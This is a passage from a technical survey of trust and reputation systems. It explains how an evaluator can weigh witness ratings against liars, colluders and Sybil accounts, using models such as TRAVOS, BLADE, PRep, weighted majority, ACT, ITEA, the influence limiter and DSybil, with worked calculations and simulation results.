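| 70% | 2.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | Never enough | 17 |

These are averages, so a cautious evaluator would want more. The last row shows a limit of simple multiplication. If honest witnesses match the evaluator 90% of the time and liars 10%, the trust ratio approaches but never exceeds 9, so nine liars can always cancel out one honest witness.

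One of two simple remedies is to drop witnesses who score below a threshold, as Huynh and colleagues do. Zhang tried a threshold of 0.5 before applying other filters. In the example, this threshold removes all 14 liars and raises the honest provider's score from 0.41 to 0.82. But the threshold has to suit the model. TRAVOS with five bins starts every stranger at 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would drop all new witnesses.

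The other remedy is a steeper discount. In Zhang's 2011 version, n ratings from a witness with trust t count as

2tn / ((1 − t)n + 2)

ratings, which can never exceed 2t / (1 − t) however many the witness files. For witnesses with long records, the cap is 18 at a trust of 0.9 and 0.22 at a trust of 0.1. One honest witness then outweighs up to 80 liars instead of eight.

### Too little experience at the start

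The most serious objection is that a newcomer, who needs testimony most, can't tell which witnesses to trust. If all strangers get the same trust value, h equals d, and the condition above reduces to H > D. The majority therefore still decides the outcome for a newcomer, even though TRAVOS never consults it explicitly.

Some experience with each witness may not be enough either. In Teacy and colleagues' tests with 50% liars and 10 earlier interactions per witness, estimates that used testimony were for a time worse than those from direct evidence alone. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions per witness.

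An evaluator and a witness can also have few providers in common. In Xiong and colleagues' Ethereum data, witnesses filed only about five records each, across 1,559 providers in total. If purchases and reports were spread evenly, an evaluator that had bought from 20 of these providers would have a provider in common with about one witness in 16.

An evaluator can improve on this by choosing its purchases. One purchase from a provider with 30 reports lets it check up to 30 witnesses, and twenty such purchases cost 20 cents at a cent per query. The evaluator should include some providers with bad reports. It discovers false praise when a recommended provider fails, but if it avoids every provider with a bad report, it never learns which of those reports were false. In TRAVOS, a witness that only bad-mouths would then keep its starting accuracy of 0.2 indefinitely.

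The operator also chooses how much to trust strangers. Huynh and colleagues point out that a default of 0 excludes new witnesses until their reports prove accurate. This makes fresh Sybil accounts useless and removes the gain from whitewashing. It also leaves newcomers with no usable testimony, so they have to start with small purchases or find a witness they can trust for other reasons.

### Camouflage

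Suppose the evaluator has followed a witness's high ratings 40 times, with 38 successes. TRAVOS gives this witness an accuracy of 0.99. If the witness then recommends five frauds and the evaluator trusts all of them, the accuracy is still 0.73, because the long honest record slows its decline. Giving recent outcomes more weight speeds up the response, but it also makes honest witnesses lose trust faster after bad luck.

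Witnesses that mix lies with truth are harder to punish. Huynh and colleagues found that evaluators still did well against witnesses that lied 25% or 75% of the time. Under their formula, however, a witness can lie often and keep a positive average score. If its honest reports differ from the evaluator's experience by 0.2 on average, each scores 0.8 on average, while each detected lie scores −1. The witness's average then stays above zero as long as it lies less than 44% of the time. A witness that lies 25% of the time averages 0.35, which is below the newcomer's default of 0.5, so it would gain by opening a new account.

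iCLUB can catch a trusted witness that starts to lie, as it did with witness 8, but only if most of the listed witnesses stay honest. If seven of ten turn at once, their cluster contains more of the list and iCLUB keeps it. Colluders can therefore prepare by rating popular providers truthfully, which costs them little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be wrong if the evaluator's other purchases cover only providers about which the colluders told the truth. Past agreement is stronger evidence when lying on those earlier occasions would also have been profitable.

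### Honest witnesses with different experiences

A witness can also lose trust without lying. A provider may serve a valued customer better than others, or it may have changed since the witness used it. Zhang describes a witness that truthfully recommends a seller shortly before the seller starts to cheat. TRAVOS counts this against the witness because it assumes that providers don't change. Time windows reduce the problem by comparing ratings from about the same period, but they leave fewer pairs to compare.

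Teacy and colleagues argue that the discount is still appropriate when providers regularly treat a witness better than the evaluator, because the witness's reports are then a poor guide to what the evaluator will get, whatever the reason for the unequal treatment. The same applies when tastes differ. Huynh and colleagues define accuracy as usefulness to a particular evaluator, so a witness with low credibility has not necessarily lied. Their tolerance allows for ordinary differences, but they set it to 0.5 by hand, knowing that honest ratings in their simulation never differed by more. An operator of a real market would have to estimate how much honest ratings differ, using witnesses it knows to be honest.

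The reply is weaker if only some providers discriminate. A witness in a region where the freight service always fails may agree with an evaluator in another region about every other provider. The evaluator would then give the witness a high trust value, and the witness's accurate report on the freight service would mislead the evaluator. Separate trust values for each region or type of service would help, but each would rest on a smaller sample of shared experience.

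When honest witnesses are scarce, discarding those with unusual tastes also loses useful testimony. Liu and colleagues suggest using a larger cluster radius to keep them, though this risks admitting liars. If a witness differs from the evaluator in a consistent way, the evaluator can instead learn to translate its reports. The same approach can extract information from a liar whose lies follow a consistent pattern.

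## Correcting for false reports instead of discarding them

A witness that always reports the opposite of what it saw is as useful as an honest one if the evaluator knows it does this. Correcting its reports preserves information that discounting by shared history would lose, and can work even if every witness lies. However, a liar can change its behavior once it notices the correction.

### The information in a lie

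Suppose half of all freight services are good, and a witness says correctly whether a service is good or bad with probability a. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of it. After the report, the remaining uncertainty is

H(a) = −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

so the report supplies 1 − H(a) bits. If the witness is right 90% of the time, H is 0.47 and the report supplies 0.53 bits. Swapping a and 1 − a leaves the formula unchanged, so a witness who is right only 10% of the time also supplies 0.53 bits. One who is right 70% of the time supplies 0.12, and one who is right half the time supplies none.

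Bayes' rule turns this into a decision. A good service gets the report "bad" with probability 1 − a, and a bad service gets it with probability a. The report therefore multiplies the odds that the service is good by (1 − a)/a, which is 9 when a is 0.1. On a logarithmic scale the factors add up, so each witness gets a vote with the weight

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

Each witness's vote is weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the witness's accuracy. The weight is 2.2 for an accuracy of 0.9, zero for 0.5 and −2.2 for 0.1. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other voting rule is right more often, as long as the witnesses err independently and the evaluator knows their accuracies.

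If three independent witnesses, each right 10% of the time, all call the freight service bad, then starting from even odds, the odds that it is good become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A majority filter would classify the service as bad.

If the three accounts belong to one party that files the same report from each, they count as one report, and the odds are only 9 to 1. Even a 10% chance that the three are one party lowers the odds from 729 to 1 to about 68 to 1, because a good service then gets three "bad" reports with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.746, and a bad service gets them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109.

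The evaluator also has to estimate the witnesses' accuracies, since decision makers usually don't know them, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*. If the evaluator has checked ten reports from each witness and found one correct, the beta score for the witness's accuracy is 2/12. Each "bad" report then multiplies the odds of "good" by 5 instead of 9, and three of them give 125 to 1. The evaluator has to check the reports against outcomes, because the reports alone fit the truth and its exact opposite equally well.

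### BLADE

Regan and colleagues built BLADE in 2006 to learn such habits. For each provider, it counts how often each outcome occurs, such as a punctual or a late delivery. For each witness, it counts how often each rating follows each outcome. The evaluator can't see the delivery that a witness is rating, so BLADE divides the rating among the possible outcomes:

share of an outcome = P(outcome) × P(rating, given outcome) / (sum of this product over all outcomes)

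It adds these fractions to both sets of counts. A witness that rates at random ends up with similar counts for every outcome, so its ratings barely change any estimate, and the model needs no separate rule for dropping it.

In the first section's example, a witness rated a punctual seller unfavorably nine times and then favorably once. If all counts start at 1, BLADE estimates that this witness gives a favorable rating after 16% of punctual deliveries and 38% of late ones. A favorable rating of an unknown seller then multiplies the odds of a late delivery by 2.4. This correction is in the right direction but weak, because the ratings of one punctual seller reveal little about how the witness rates late ones. To learn that, the evaluator also has to know some bad sellers.

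In the 2006 simulation, the evaluator bought from 11 sellers whose success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, then used 20 witnesses to judge 11 sellers it had never tried. Liars reported the opposite of each outcome. As the share of liars among the witnesses rose from 0 to 100%, the errors of TRAVOS and the Whitby filter grew, while BLADE's stayed the same. When Regan and colleagues replaced the liars with witnesses who added random noise to their ratings, BLADE did about as well as the other two models.

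These liars were ideal for BLADE because they inverted every report about every seller. Regan and colleagues also considered a witness that rates everyone consistently except an accomplice, but expected it to do little harm because an evaluator would consult many witnesses. That assumes few of them collude. Suppose seven witnesses who have been right 90% of the time praise a bad accomplice, and three equally accurate honest witnesses criticize it. The calculated odds that the accomplice is good are then 9^4, or 6,561 to 1, even though it is bad.

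### PRep

*PRep* (Haghpanah and desJardins, 2012) models each witness as realistic, optimistic or pessimistic. An optimist with a bias of ω reports each bad interaction as good with probability ω and reports good ones accurately, while a pessimist does the reverse. PRep considers 15 types: one realistic, seven optimistic and seven pessimistic, with biases from 0.1 to 0.7.

The evaluator first deals with a provider that the witness also knows. It computes how probable the witness's report would be under each type, given what it has learned about that provider, and picks the most probable type. It can then correct the witness's reports on other providers. For an optimist,

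true good = (reported good − ω × total) / (1 − ω)

If an optimist with ω = 0.4 reports 14 good interactions out of 20, the corrected estimate is (14 − 0.4 × 20) / 0.6 = 10 good interactions. Dividing by 1 − ω magnifies chance variation in the reports. At ω = 0.7, a report that is off by one interaction changes the estimate by more than three.

At the same error rate, a witness that errs in only one direction provides more information than one that errs in both. If half of all interactions are bad, an optimist with ω = 0.4 misreports 20% of all interactions. When it reports a bad interaction it is always right, although its reports of good ones are unreliable, and each report provides 0.40 bits on average. A witness that misreports 20% of interactions in both directions provides 0.28 bits.

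Haghpanah and desJardins tested PRep in repeated prisoner's dilemma games, where cooperation counts as a good interaction and defection as a bad one. They compared it with HAPTIC, which judges others from direct evidence alone. With one witness at a time and only 15% of witnesses realistic, HAPTIC scored 1.89 points per round and PRep scored 2.17. An evaluator whose witnesses all told the truth scored 2.18, so correcting biased reports worked nearly as well as having truthful ones.

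In the comparison between PRep and TRAVOS, the evaluator had ten witnesses and ten interactions of its own with the provider, and 41% of witnesses were realistic. The average error in the provider's estimated competence was 0.078 for TRAVOS and 0.043 for PRep, and PRep's earnings were about 9% higher. PRep's advantage disappeared when the evaluator had 30 interactions of its own.

PRep works when most witnesses are biased, but that is different from most witnesses lying to produce one particular result. The simulated biases were centered on zero, so optimists and pessimists partly cancelled out. No witness inverted its reports, and each had the same bias towards every provider. PRep also assumes that witnesses don't know whether the evaluator has already dealt with the provider. A liar that knew could tell the truth when the evaluator was able to check and lie otherwise.

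Some witness types were hard to identify even when witnesses did not act strategically. An optimist has nothing to exaggerate when reporting on a provider that always cooperates, so it looks realistic. PRep classified about 28 of 100 witnesses as realistic when only about 7 were. As with BLADE, the remedy is to compare reports on both good and bad providers.

A witness that is honest 70% of the time supplies only 0.12 bits of information per report if its errors are random, so it should have little influence. Haghpanah and desJardins nevertheless criticize BLADE for discounting such a witness. A better test of BLADE and their own model is a witness that chooses its errors to be as unhelpful as possible.

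### Attackers who make their reports useless

In *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015) looked for the lies that give an evaluator the least information. A witness that consistently lies is a poor attacker by this standard, because the evaluator can invert its reports. The strongest attack makes any given report equally probable whatever the witness saw.

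In this model, a witness has had n interactions with a provider, and every number of good ones from 0 to n is equally likely beforehand. The witness is honest with probability p, which the evaluator knows. If a dishonest witness always lies and picks each of the n false numbers equally often, any particular false number is reported with probability (1 − p)/n. This equals p when p = 1/(n + 1), and the report is then worthless because the true number is no more likely to be reported than any false one. If p is lower still, dishonest witnesses have to tell the truth sometimes to keep the report worthless, because otherwise the evaluator could infer that the reported number is less likely than the others to be true.

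Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three cards, an ace, a king and a queen, where the highest card wins. Alice has the king and asks Bob which card he has. If she knows that Bob always lies and he answers "queen", she can conclude that he has the ace.

Dishonest witnesses can make reports worthless only if p, the probability that a witness is honest, is at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of interactions reported. This limit is one half for a single interaction but one eleventh for ten, so a report on ten interactions can carry a little information even when most witnesses are dishonest. Suppose p is 0.3 and a witness reports nine good interactions out of ten. Under the strongest attack, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.3 to nine good interactions and 0.07 to each of the other ten possible counts. Its expected score for the provider is then 0.58, compared with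 0.83 if it trusted the witness and 0.50 if it ignored the report.

Wang and colleagues turned this calculation into a method that always assumes the strongest attack. In their simulations, its predictions were closer to the truth than those of TRAVOS and BLADE, which tended to be overconfident. This held for the strongest attack and for 90 other strategies made by mixing it with random ones. The method also outperformed TRAVOS when given TRAVOS's imperfect estimates of p. However, the simulated liars acted independently. Liars who agree on one false number can look just like the honest group, in which case a finer scale no longer protects the evaluator.

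A second paper dealt with collusion. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*, considered m witnesses who have each observed one good or bad result. The evaluator knows that k of them collude, but not which ones. With four witnesses and two colluders, the truth can differ from the reports in zero, one or two places, which makes 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 possibilities. The strongest colluders make all 11 equally likely, and to do this each of them tells the truth three times in eleven. The reports then supply

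m − log₂(number of possibilities)

or 0.54 bits out of a possible four. If both colluders always lied, only six possibilities would remain, and the reports would supply 1.42 bits.

With 30 witnesses and 20 colluders, the strongest attack leaves 0.03 bits out of 30, and ballot-stuffing leaves about 5.8. For colluders who always lie, the paper's formula gives 30 − log₂ C(30, 20) = 5.2 bits, slightly less than for ballot-stuffing. The paper reports 22.5 bits because it uses a base-10 logarithm in a calculation that otherwise uses base 2, and so wrongly concludes that lying is a much weaker attack than ballot-stuffing. An evaluator that knew which 20 witnesses were lying could recover all 30 bits, so most of the loss comes from not knowing whose reports to invert.

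Collusion gave attackers little extra advantage in this model. With ten attackers among 30 witnesses, the strongest independent attack left 4.38 bits of information, and the strongest collusive attack left 4.34. However, the model treats the 30 observations as unrelated coin flips. When all witnesses report on the same provider, honest reports tend to agree, and colluders can imitate that agreement.

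Later work from the same group favors keeping doubtful witnesses. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks* that blocking suspicious witnesses can only reduce robustness, while observing transactions increases it. In theory, receiving a report does no harm because an evaluator that interprets it correctly can give it no weight, but misinterpreting a report can be very harmful in practice.

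### Decisions with a guarantee

In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun (2024) asked which rule has the highest guaranteed chance of a correct decision. In their model, an honest witness always reports the truth. A malicious one knows the rule, can coordinate its report with others, and reports whatever does the most damage. The evaluator knows the probability that each witness is honest. This differs from the probability that the witness's report is true, because malicious witnesses may tell the truth when it suits them.

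A rule is safe for a group of witnesses if it gives the right answer whenever exactly that group is honest, whatever the others say. The two-worlds argument shows that no rule can be safe for two groups with no member in common. The best rule is therefore safe for a collection of groups, every two of which share a member, chosen to maximize the probability that the honest group is in the collection.

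If witnesses are honest independently of one another, each with a probability p above one half, the best rule is a vote that weights each witness by ln(p / (1 − p)). When the probabilities are all equal, this reduces to a simple majority, which *Provably robust decisions based on potentially malicious sources of information* (Muller, Wang and Sun, 2020) identified as a special case. For probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first witness outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow the first witness alone, which guarantees a correct decision at least 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority.

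The formula gives a negative weight to a witness whose probability of honesty is below one half, but the best rule ignores that witness instead of inverting its report. Wang, Muller and Sun give an example with three witnesses whose probabilities of honesty are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. Ignoring the third witness and following the first guarantees 65% accuracy. If the third has a negative weight, its report decides the outcome whenever the first two disagree. A malicious third witness can then tell the truth, and the evaluator will choose the opposite. The rule is therefore certain to be right only when the first two are both honest, which has a probability of 39%.

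If every witness is more likely to be malicious than honest, the evaluator should ignore them all. Suppose each witness is honest with probability 0.3, and malicious witnesses tell the truth 2/7 of the time. A report is then true with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, so no number of reports helps answer a yes-or-no question.

But a dishonest majority doesn't always lead to this result. If seven witnesses are each honest with probability 0.1 and three with probability 0.8, a majority vote among those three alone guarantees 89.6% accuracy. Adding a thousand more of the less honest witnesses wouldn't change this.

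Collusion can also make the witnesses' honesty dependent. Suppose two accounts belong to one party that is honest with probability 0.65, and a third witness is honest with probability 0.70. An evaluator that treats all three as independent takes a majority vote and calculates a guarantee of 74%. But the two accounts together always decide the vote, so the guarantee is only 65%, lower than the 70% from following the third witness alone.

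To find the best rule in general, the evaluator would list every group of witnesses that might be exactly the honest ones, with its probability, and look for the most probable collection in which every two groups share a witness. Wang, Muller and Sun prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a given number of points that are all linked to one another. It turns each point into a possible honest group and each link into a witness that two groups share. A fast way to find the best rule would therefore solve the clique problem quickly too.

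Approximate methods still help. In simulations with 3 to 11 witnesses whose honesty was interdependent, a search that repeatedly swapped groups in and out usually did best, and simple majority voting did clearly worst. The harder practical problem is obtaining the probabilities, which the paper assumes are known.

Choosing among answers at random can do better still. In one example with 11 witnesses, there is a 67% chance that at least ten are honest and a 33% chance that only four are. The best non-random rule guarantees a 79% chance of choosing the correct answer. Choosing at random among answers with at least four supporters guarantees 83.5%, because at most two answers can have that much support. If the evaluator could test those two answers with a purchase, it could do better than either rule.

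These guarantees assume that honest witnesses never make mistakes, and an operator can allow for mistakes only by lowering the probabilities of honesty. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity* found that differences in taste also make a system less robust against attacks.

### Liars who know they are being inverted

The 729 to 1 example is fragile for the same reason as the negative weight. If the three liars learn that the evaluator inverts their reports, they can truthfully call a bad service bad, and the evaluator will buy from it, 99.9% confident that it is good. If the evaluator had ignored them, it would have stayed at even odds.

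An evaluator can allow for the possibility that the liars have jointly switched to telling the truth. If the probability of a switch is s, the odds from their reports can't exceed (1 − s)/s, however many reports there are. With a 5% chance of a switch, the limit is 19 to 1, and the three reports give 18.5 to 1.

The evaluator can also forget old evidence faster, as BLADE does by multiplying all its counts by a factor δ after each observation. If a liar was wrong in 36 of 40 checked reports and then starts telling the truth, an evaluator that forgets nothing needs 32 truthful reports before it stops inverting what the liar says. With a δ of 0.9, it needs only six. Regan and colleagues found that forgetting made BLADE recover much faster from a change, but also made its estimates less stable. Six wrong decisions may still be too many if the orders are large.

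A liar that adapts has to tell the truth part of the time. If the evaluator expects this, the liar can at most make its reports worthless, which leaves the evaluator no worse off than it would be without witnesses. But this protects only an evaluator that has already reduced the weight it gives those reports to zero. One that still assumes the liar follows its old pattern can lose badly.

The second reply is that many inaccurate witnesses aren't trying to fool anyone. If a customer dislikes a feature that the evaluator wants, or a program reports its scores on a reversed scale, there is no reason for the reports to change in response to the correction. BLADE and PRep suit such witnesses well. An attacker who writes reports for thousands of evaluators may also be unable to adapt to one that keeps its records private, although a marketplace that applies the same correction for everyone loses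 this advantage.

Correction therefore seems most useful when witnesses have stable differences in taste or habit, and least useful against paid or coordinated liars, because inverting their praise often yields no information. An evaluator that can't tell why a witness is usually wrong should give that witness zero weight, and use a negative weight only when a mistaken purchase would cost little.

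## Learning from outcomes which witnesses to believe

Correcting a liar's reports requires some idea of how the liar behaves, but an evaluator that buys often can learn which witnesses to believe without knowing this. It starts by giving every witness the same influence, and after each purchase it reduces the influence of those who were wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction with expert advice and have proved guarantees for it that hold even when liars coordinate and know how the evaluator adjusts their influence.

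### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth published the basic method in 1994 under the name weighted majority. Each of N witnesses starts with a weight of 1, and the evaluator repeats three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the witnesses who call a provider good and of those who call it bad, and believe the side with the larger total.
2. See how the provider turns out.
3. Multiply the weight of each witness who was wrong by a factor β below one, for example 1/2.

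Suppose β is 1/2 and one witness is always right. Whenever the evaluator makes a mistake, the witnesses who were wrong held at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. It can't fall below 1, because the perfect witness never loses any weight. So N × (3/4)^M is at least 1, which gives

M ≤ ln(N) / ln(4/3)

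With 100 witnesses the evaluator makes at most 16 mistakes, and with a million at most 48. Adding liars raises this limit slowly because it grows with the logarithm of the total number of witnesses. If h witnesses are always right instead of one, N/h replaces N in the formula, so an evaluator with 30 perfect witnesses among 100 makes at most four mistakes.

The bound covers every strategy the liars might use, but some do more damage than others. If 99 liars all lie every time, the evaluator makes seven mistakes before their combined weight drops below that of the one honest witness. If they take turns, so that those lying at any time hold barely half of the total weight, they can cause about 14 mistakes.

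Repeated multiplication also removes the limit of simple discounting, under which nine liars could always cancel out one honest witness. With β = 1/2, a witness loses half its weight each time it is wrong. In ten purchases, an honest witness who is right 90% of the time is typically wrong once, while a liar who is right 10% of the time is typically wrong nine times. The honest witness then has 2^8, or 256, times the liar's weight.

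Real witnesses aren't perfect, because good services sometimes fail. If the best witness makes m mistakes, the bound becomes

M ≤ (ln(N) + m × ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

or about 16 + 2.4m for 100 witnesses and β = 1/2. If the best witness is wrong about 10% of 1,000 purchases, the evaluator could be wrong about 257 of them, which isn't much of a guarantee.

A smoother version does better. Witnesses forecast the probability of success, and the evaluator uses the weighted average of their forecasts. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (2019), quote the standard result for T purchases. If η is √(8 × ln(N)/T), the evaluator's total loss exceeds that of the best witness by at most

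√(T × ln(N) / 2)

For 100 witnesses and 1,000 purchases this is 48, or 0.048 per purchase, and the excess per purchase keeps shrinking as T grows.

Both bounds assume that every witness comments on every provider and that the evaluator always learns the outcome, even for providers it avoided. Neither assumption usually holds in a reputation system.

### Yu and Singh's version

In 2003, Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* adapted weighted majority to testimony. In their model, a witness reports three numbers that add up to 1: its belief that the provider is trustworthy, its belief that it isn't, and an undecided remainder. The evaluator multiplies the first two numbers by the witness's weight and adds the amount removed from them to the third. If a witness with a weight of 0.2 reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the evaluator counts this as 0.16, 0.02 and 0.82. The evaluator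 thus treats a discredited witness as having no opinion. It then merges the reports with Dempster's rule, a formula for combining independent evidence.

Once the evaluator has dealt with the provider, it converts each report to a probability x and updates

weight ← weight × (1 − |x − own rating| / 2)

A witness that forecasts 0.9 for a provider the evaluator then rates at 0.1 keeps 60% of its weight. After five such errors, it has 8% left. Yu and Singh give no mistake bound for this version, and the proof for weighted majority doesn't apply because Dempster's rule isn't a weighted vote.

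In one simulation of 100 agents, ten reversed their ratings, ten exaggerated slightly upwards and ten slightly downwards. One random agent sent a query each round, so an agent averaged 50 queries in 5,000 rounds. By then the average weight of the ten reversers had fallen from 1 to about 0.2. The error in predicted ratings fell from about 0.31 at the start to below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. However, because 70% of the agents were honest, these results are little evidence of how the method would perform with a dishonest majority.

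### The Actor–Critic Trust model

In 2014, Yu and colleagues tested a more elaborate learner, the Actor–Critic Trust model (ACT), with up to 80% of witnesses malicious. ACT uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its behavior according to the rewards it receives. The actor selects which witnesses to consult and how to weigh them, and the critic measures whether a purchase left the evaluator better or worse off than usual.

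A successful purchase earns the gain minus the cost, and a failed one loses the cost. In the experiments these rewards were 4 and −1. ACT also keeps a penalty for false praise, which is the share of purchases made with a witness's advice in which the witness recommended the provider and the purchase failed. Every witness consulted then gets an update:

score ← score + ρ × (reward − usual reward − δ × false praise) × (1 − credibility)

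credibility = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over the witnesses

The usual reward is a running average in which the latest purchase counts for 40% (the learning rate ρ was 0.4), and δ was 0.1. The second formula, softmax, turns scores of any size into positive shares that add up to 1. ACT uses these shares as weights to average the testimony.

The evaluator consults the ten witnesses with the highest credibility, but tries unknown ones all the time at first and 10% of the time later on. An unknown witness gets the same weight as the least credible known witness consulted.

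ACT learns the balance between direct evidence and testimony in the same way. Each source has its own score and receives a reward of 1 if its advice alone would have matched the outcome, and −10 if not. Softmax over the two scores gives γ, the weight of direct evidence. Suppose both scores and both usual rewards are 0, so γ is 0.5. The evaluator's own record favors a provider, the testimony is against it, and the purchase succeeds. The score for direct evidence rises to 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, the score for testimony falls to −2, and γ rises to 0.90, so testimony can lose most of its influence after a single serious error.

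The update distinguishes much less between individual witnesses, because everyone consulted shares the same reward. Suppose two witnesses each have a credibility of 0.1, the first praised a provider, the second criticized it, and the usual reward is 2. If the purchase succeeds, both scores rise by 0.72, and the second witness receives no penalty for the false criticism. If it fails, the false-praise penalty reduces the first witness's weight relative to the second's by only 3.5%, whereas weighted majority would halve it. As the formulas stand, ACT has to distinguish witnesses largely by comparing purchases made on the advice of different groups.

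Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 providers and 100 witnesses. A tenth of the providers were honest and failed 10% of the time. The others started with failure rates of 40%, 60% or 80%, and these rates drifted. Each evaluator made 200 purchases. Half of the malicious witnesses shifted their scores by 0.1 to 0.4 and the other half by 0.8 to 1.0.

The main measure was the share of the possible benefit that the evaluator lost. This equals the share of purchases that failed, because every purchase brought either the best or the worst result. The table gives its average over all the mixtures of witnesses tested, from entirely honest to 80% malicious.

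| Method | Lost without collusion | Lost with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.089 | 0.183 |
| Weng and others (2010), which screens reports against the evaluator's current belief | 0.128 | 0.248 |
| Yu and Singh | 0.290 | 0.415 |

Without collusion, ACT did about as well as an evaluator that always picked honest providers, but collusion doubled its losses. When 80% of witnesses praised bad providers, Yu and Singh's method lost about 0.3 if the witnesses acted separately and 0.6 if they colluded. Yu and colleagues attribute that method's weakness partly to a rule that stops the evaluator from asking for testimony once it has enough experience of its own, because that experience goes out of date when providers change.

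The colluders praised their partners, which were the worst providers in the market, and told the truth about everyone else. This camouflage defeats any method that keeps one weight per witness. ACT keeps a separate credibility for each pair of witness and provider, so a witness can't gain credibility about one provider by telling the truth about another. But when the evaluator meets a provider it has never used, it has learned nothing about whom to believe, and such providers are the main reason to ask for testimony. The test didn't include colluders who also bad-mouthed competitors.

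In a separate experiment that weighted all witnesses equally, learning γ by itself reduced losses by 32% compared with using only direct evidence. It reduced losses by 17% compared with either a fixed γ of 0.5 or the rule from the first section that lets γ grow with experience.

### A simpler learner and a harder test

Parhizkar and colleagues suspected that ACT was needlessly complicated. Their alternative, ITEA, is the exponentially weighted average described above, with separate weights for each provider. The evaluator buys from the provider with the highest predicted success rate and then updates only that provider's weights.

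They compared ITEA with ACT, TRAVOS and MET, a method that evolves a network of trusted witnesses. One evaluator used 100 witnesses to choose among ten providers, whose success rates they drew at random between 0.1 and 0.9. Each run lasted until the evaluator had made 50 successful purchases, and they averaged the share of failures over 100 sets of providers. An evaluator that always used the best of the ten providers would fail about 14% of the time. These are the results with 90% dishonest witnesses:

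| What the dishonest witnesses report | ITEA | ACT | TRAVOS | MET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest score for every provider | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| The highest score for every provider | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| A random score for each provider | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The highest score for bad providers, the truth about good ones | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| The lowest score for good providers, the truth about bad ones | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

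The impressive results in the first two rows are against weak attacks. A liar that gives every provider the same score doesn't change their order, so the few honest witnesses decide which one comes first, and even a plain average would choose correctly.

The last attack defeats all four methods. In a small example, one provider succeeds 90% of the time and another 40%. Of 100 witnesses, 90 are liars who give the good provider 0 but report the poor one truthfully. The average report is 0.09 for the good provider and 0.40 for the poor one, so the evaluator buys from the poor one. Every witness forecast that provider's performance accurately, so none loses influence relative to another, and the evaluator keeps buying from it. With 40% liars, the good provider would average 0.54 and the evaluator would choose it. In the tests, ITEA's failure rate under this attack was 0.16 with 40% liars and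 0.59 with 70%.

A few trial purchases would break the deadlock. After three successes with the good provider, ITEA's weights would raise the provider's predicted success rate from 0.09 to 0.53, and a provider this good has a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row. But the evaluator has to make these purchases against the advice of nearly all its witnesses. Cairn's strict rule failed for a similar reason, by cutting off the traffic that would have produced evidence.

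ITEA took 0.23 seconds for 50 purchases, compared with 0.8 for ACT, 11 for TRAVOS and 54 for MET. Its failure rates were mostly close to those of TRAVOS. Parhizkar and colleagues held the providers' success rates constant and made every evaluator choose by testimony alone. The second condition was somewhat unfair to ACT, because it removed direct evidence, ACT's main defense when most witnesses were malicious.

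### Limiting what a newcomer can do

In all these methods a new account starts with some influence, so an attacker can use it up and then open another account. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed making witnesses earn their influence. The evaluator keeps a prediction about a provider, and each new report changes it. When the outcome arrives, the evaluator works out how much each change reduced or increased the prediction's error. A witness's record is the sum of these contributions, and the limiter scales down the witness's next report so that the damage can't exceed that record plus a small starting allowance.

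*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) explains that an operator can keep the total damage from n false accounts below c by setting the allowance to c/n. The guarantee requires no assumption about how many witnesses are honest.

Suppose c is 1, n is 1,000 and the error is the squared difference from the outcome. A new witness then has an allowance of 0.001. If the prediction is 0.5, the witness can move it by only about 0.001 in either direction. If the move was right, the witness earns roughly 0.001 and its allowance doubles. The witness needs about ten correct reports in a row before it can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.8. Protecting against a million accounts instead of a thousand would require about ten more correct reports.

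The evaluator loses useful information from honest newcomers in the meantime. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per honest witness grows no faster than log(n/c), and that no method with the same protection can avoid a loss of that order. Distinguishing a well-informed witness from a lucky guesser takes many reports, and a robust system has to restrict both until then. A system that is safe against unlimited false accounts must therefore ignore all witnesses.

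The limiter also makes camouflage less useful. A liar who repeats what others have already said about a popular provider barely changes the prediction, so it gains almost nothing. But the limiter measures only a report's immediate effect. An attacker may be able to use one report to distort how the system interprets later ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil* (2009), designed a defense for sites where people vote for news stories or files. An item is either good or bad for a given user, and accounts can only vote in favor. The user repeatedly picks one item from a set:

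1. Every account starts with a trust of 0.
2. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, the user takes such an item. If no item reaches it, the user picks one at random.
3. If an item below the threshold turns out to be good, its voters with no trust share a fixed amount equally, and then all its voters' trust doubles.
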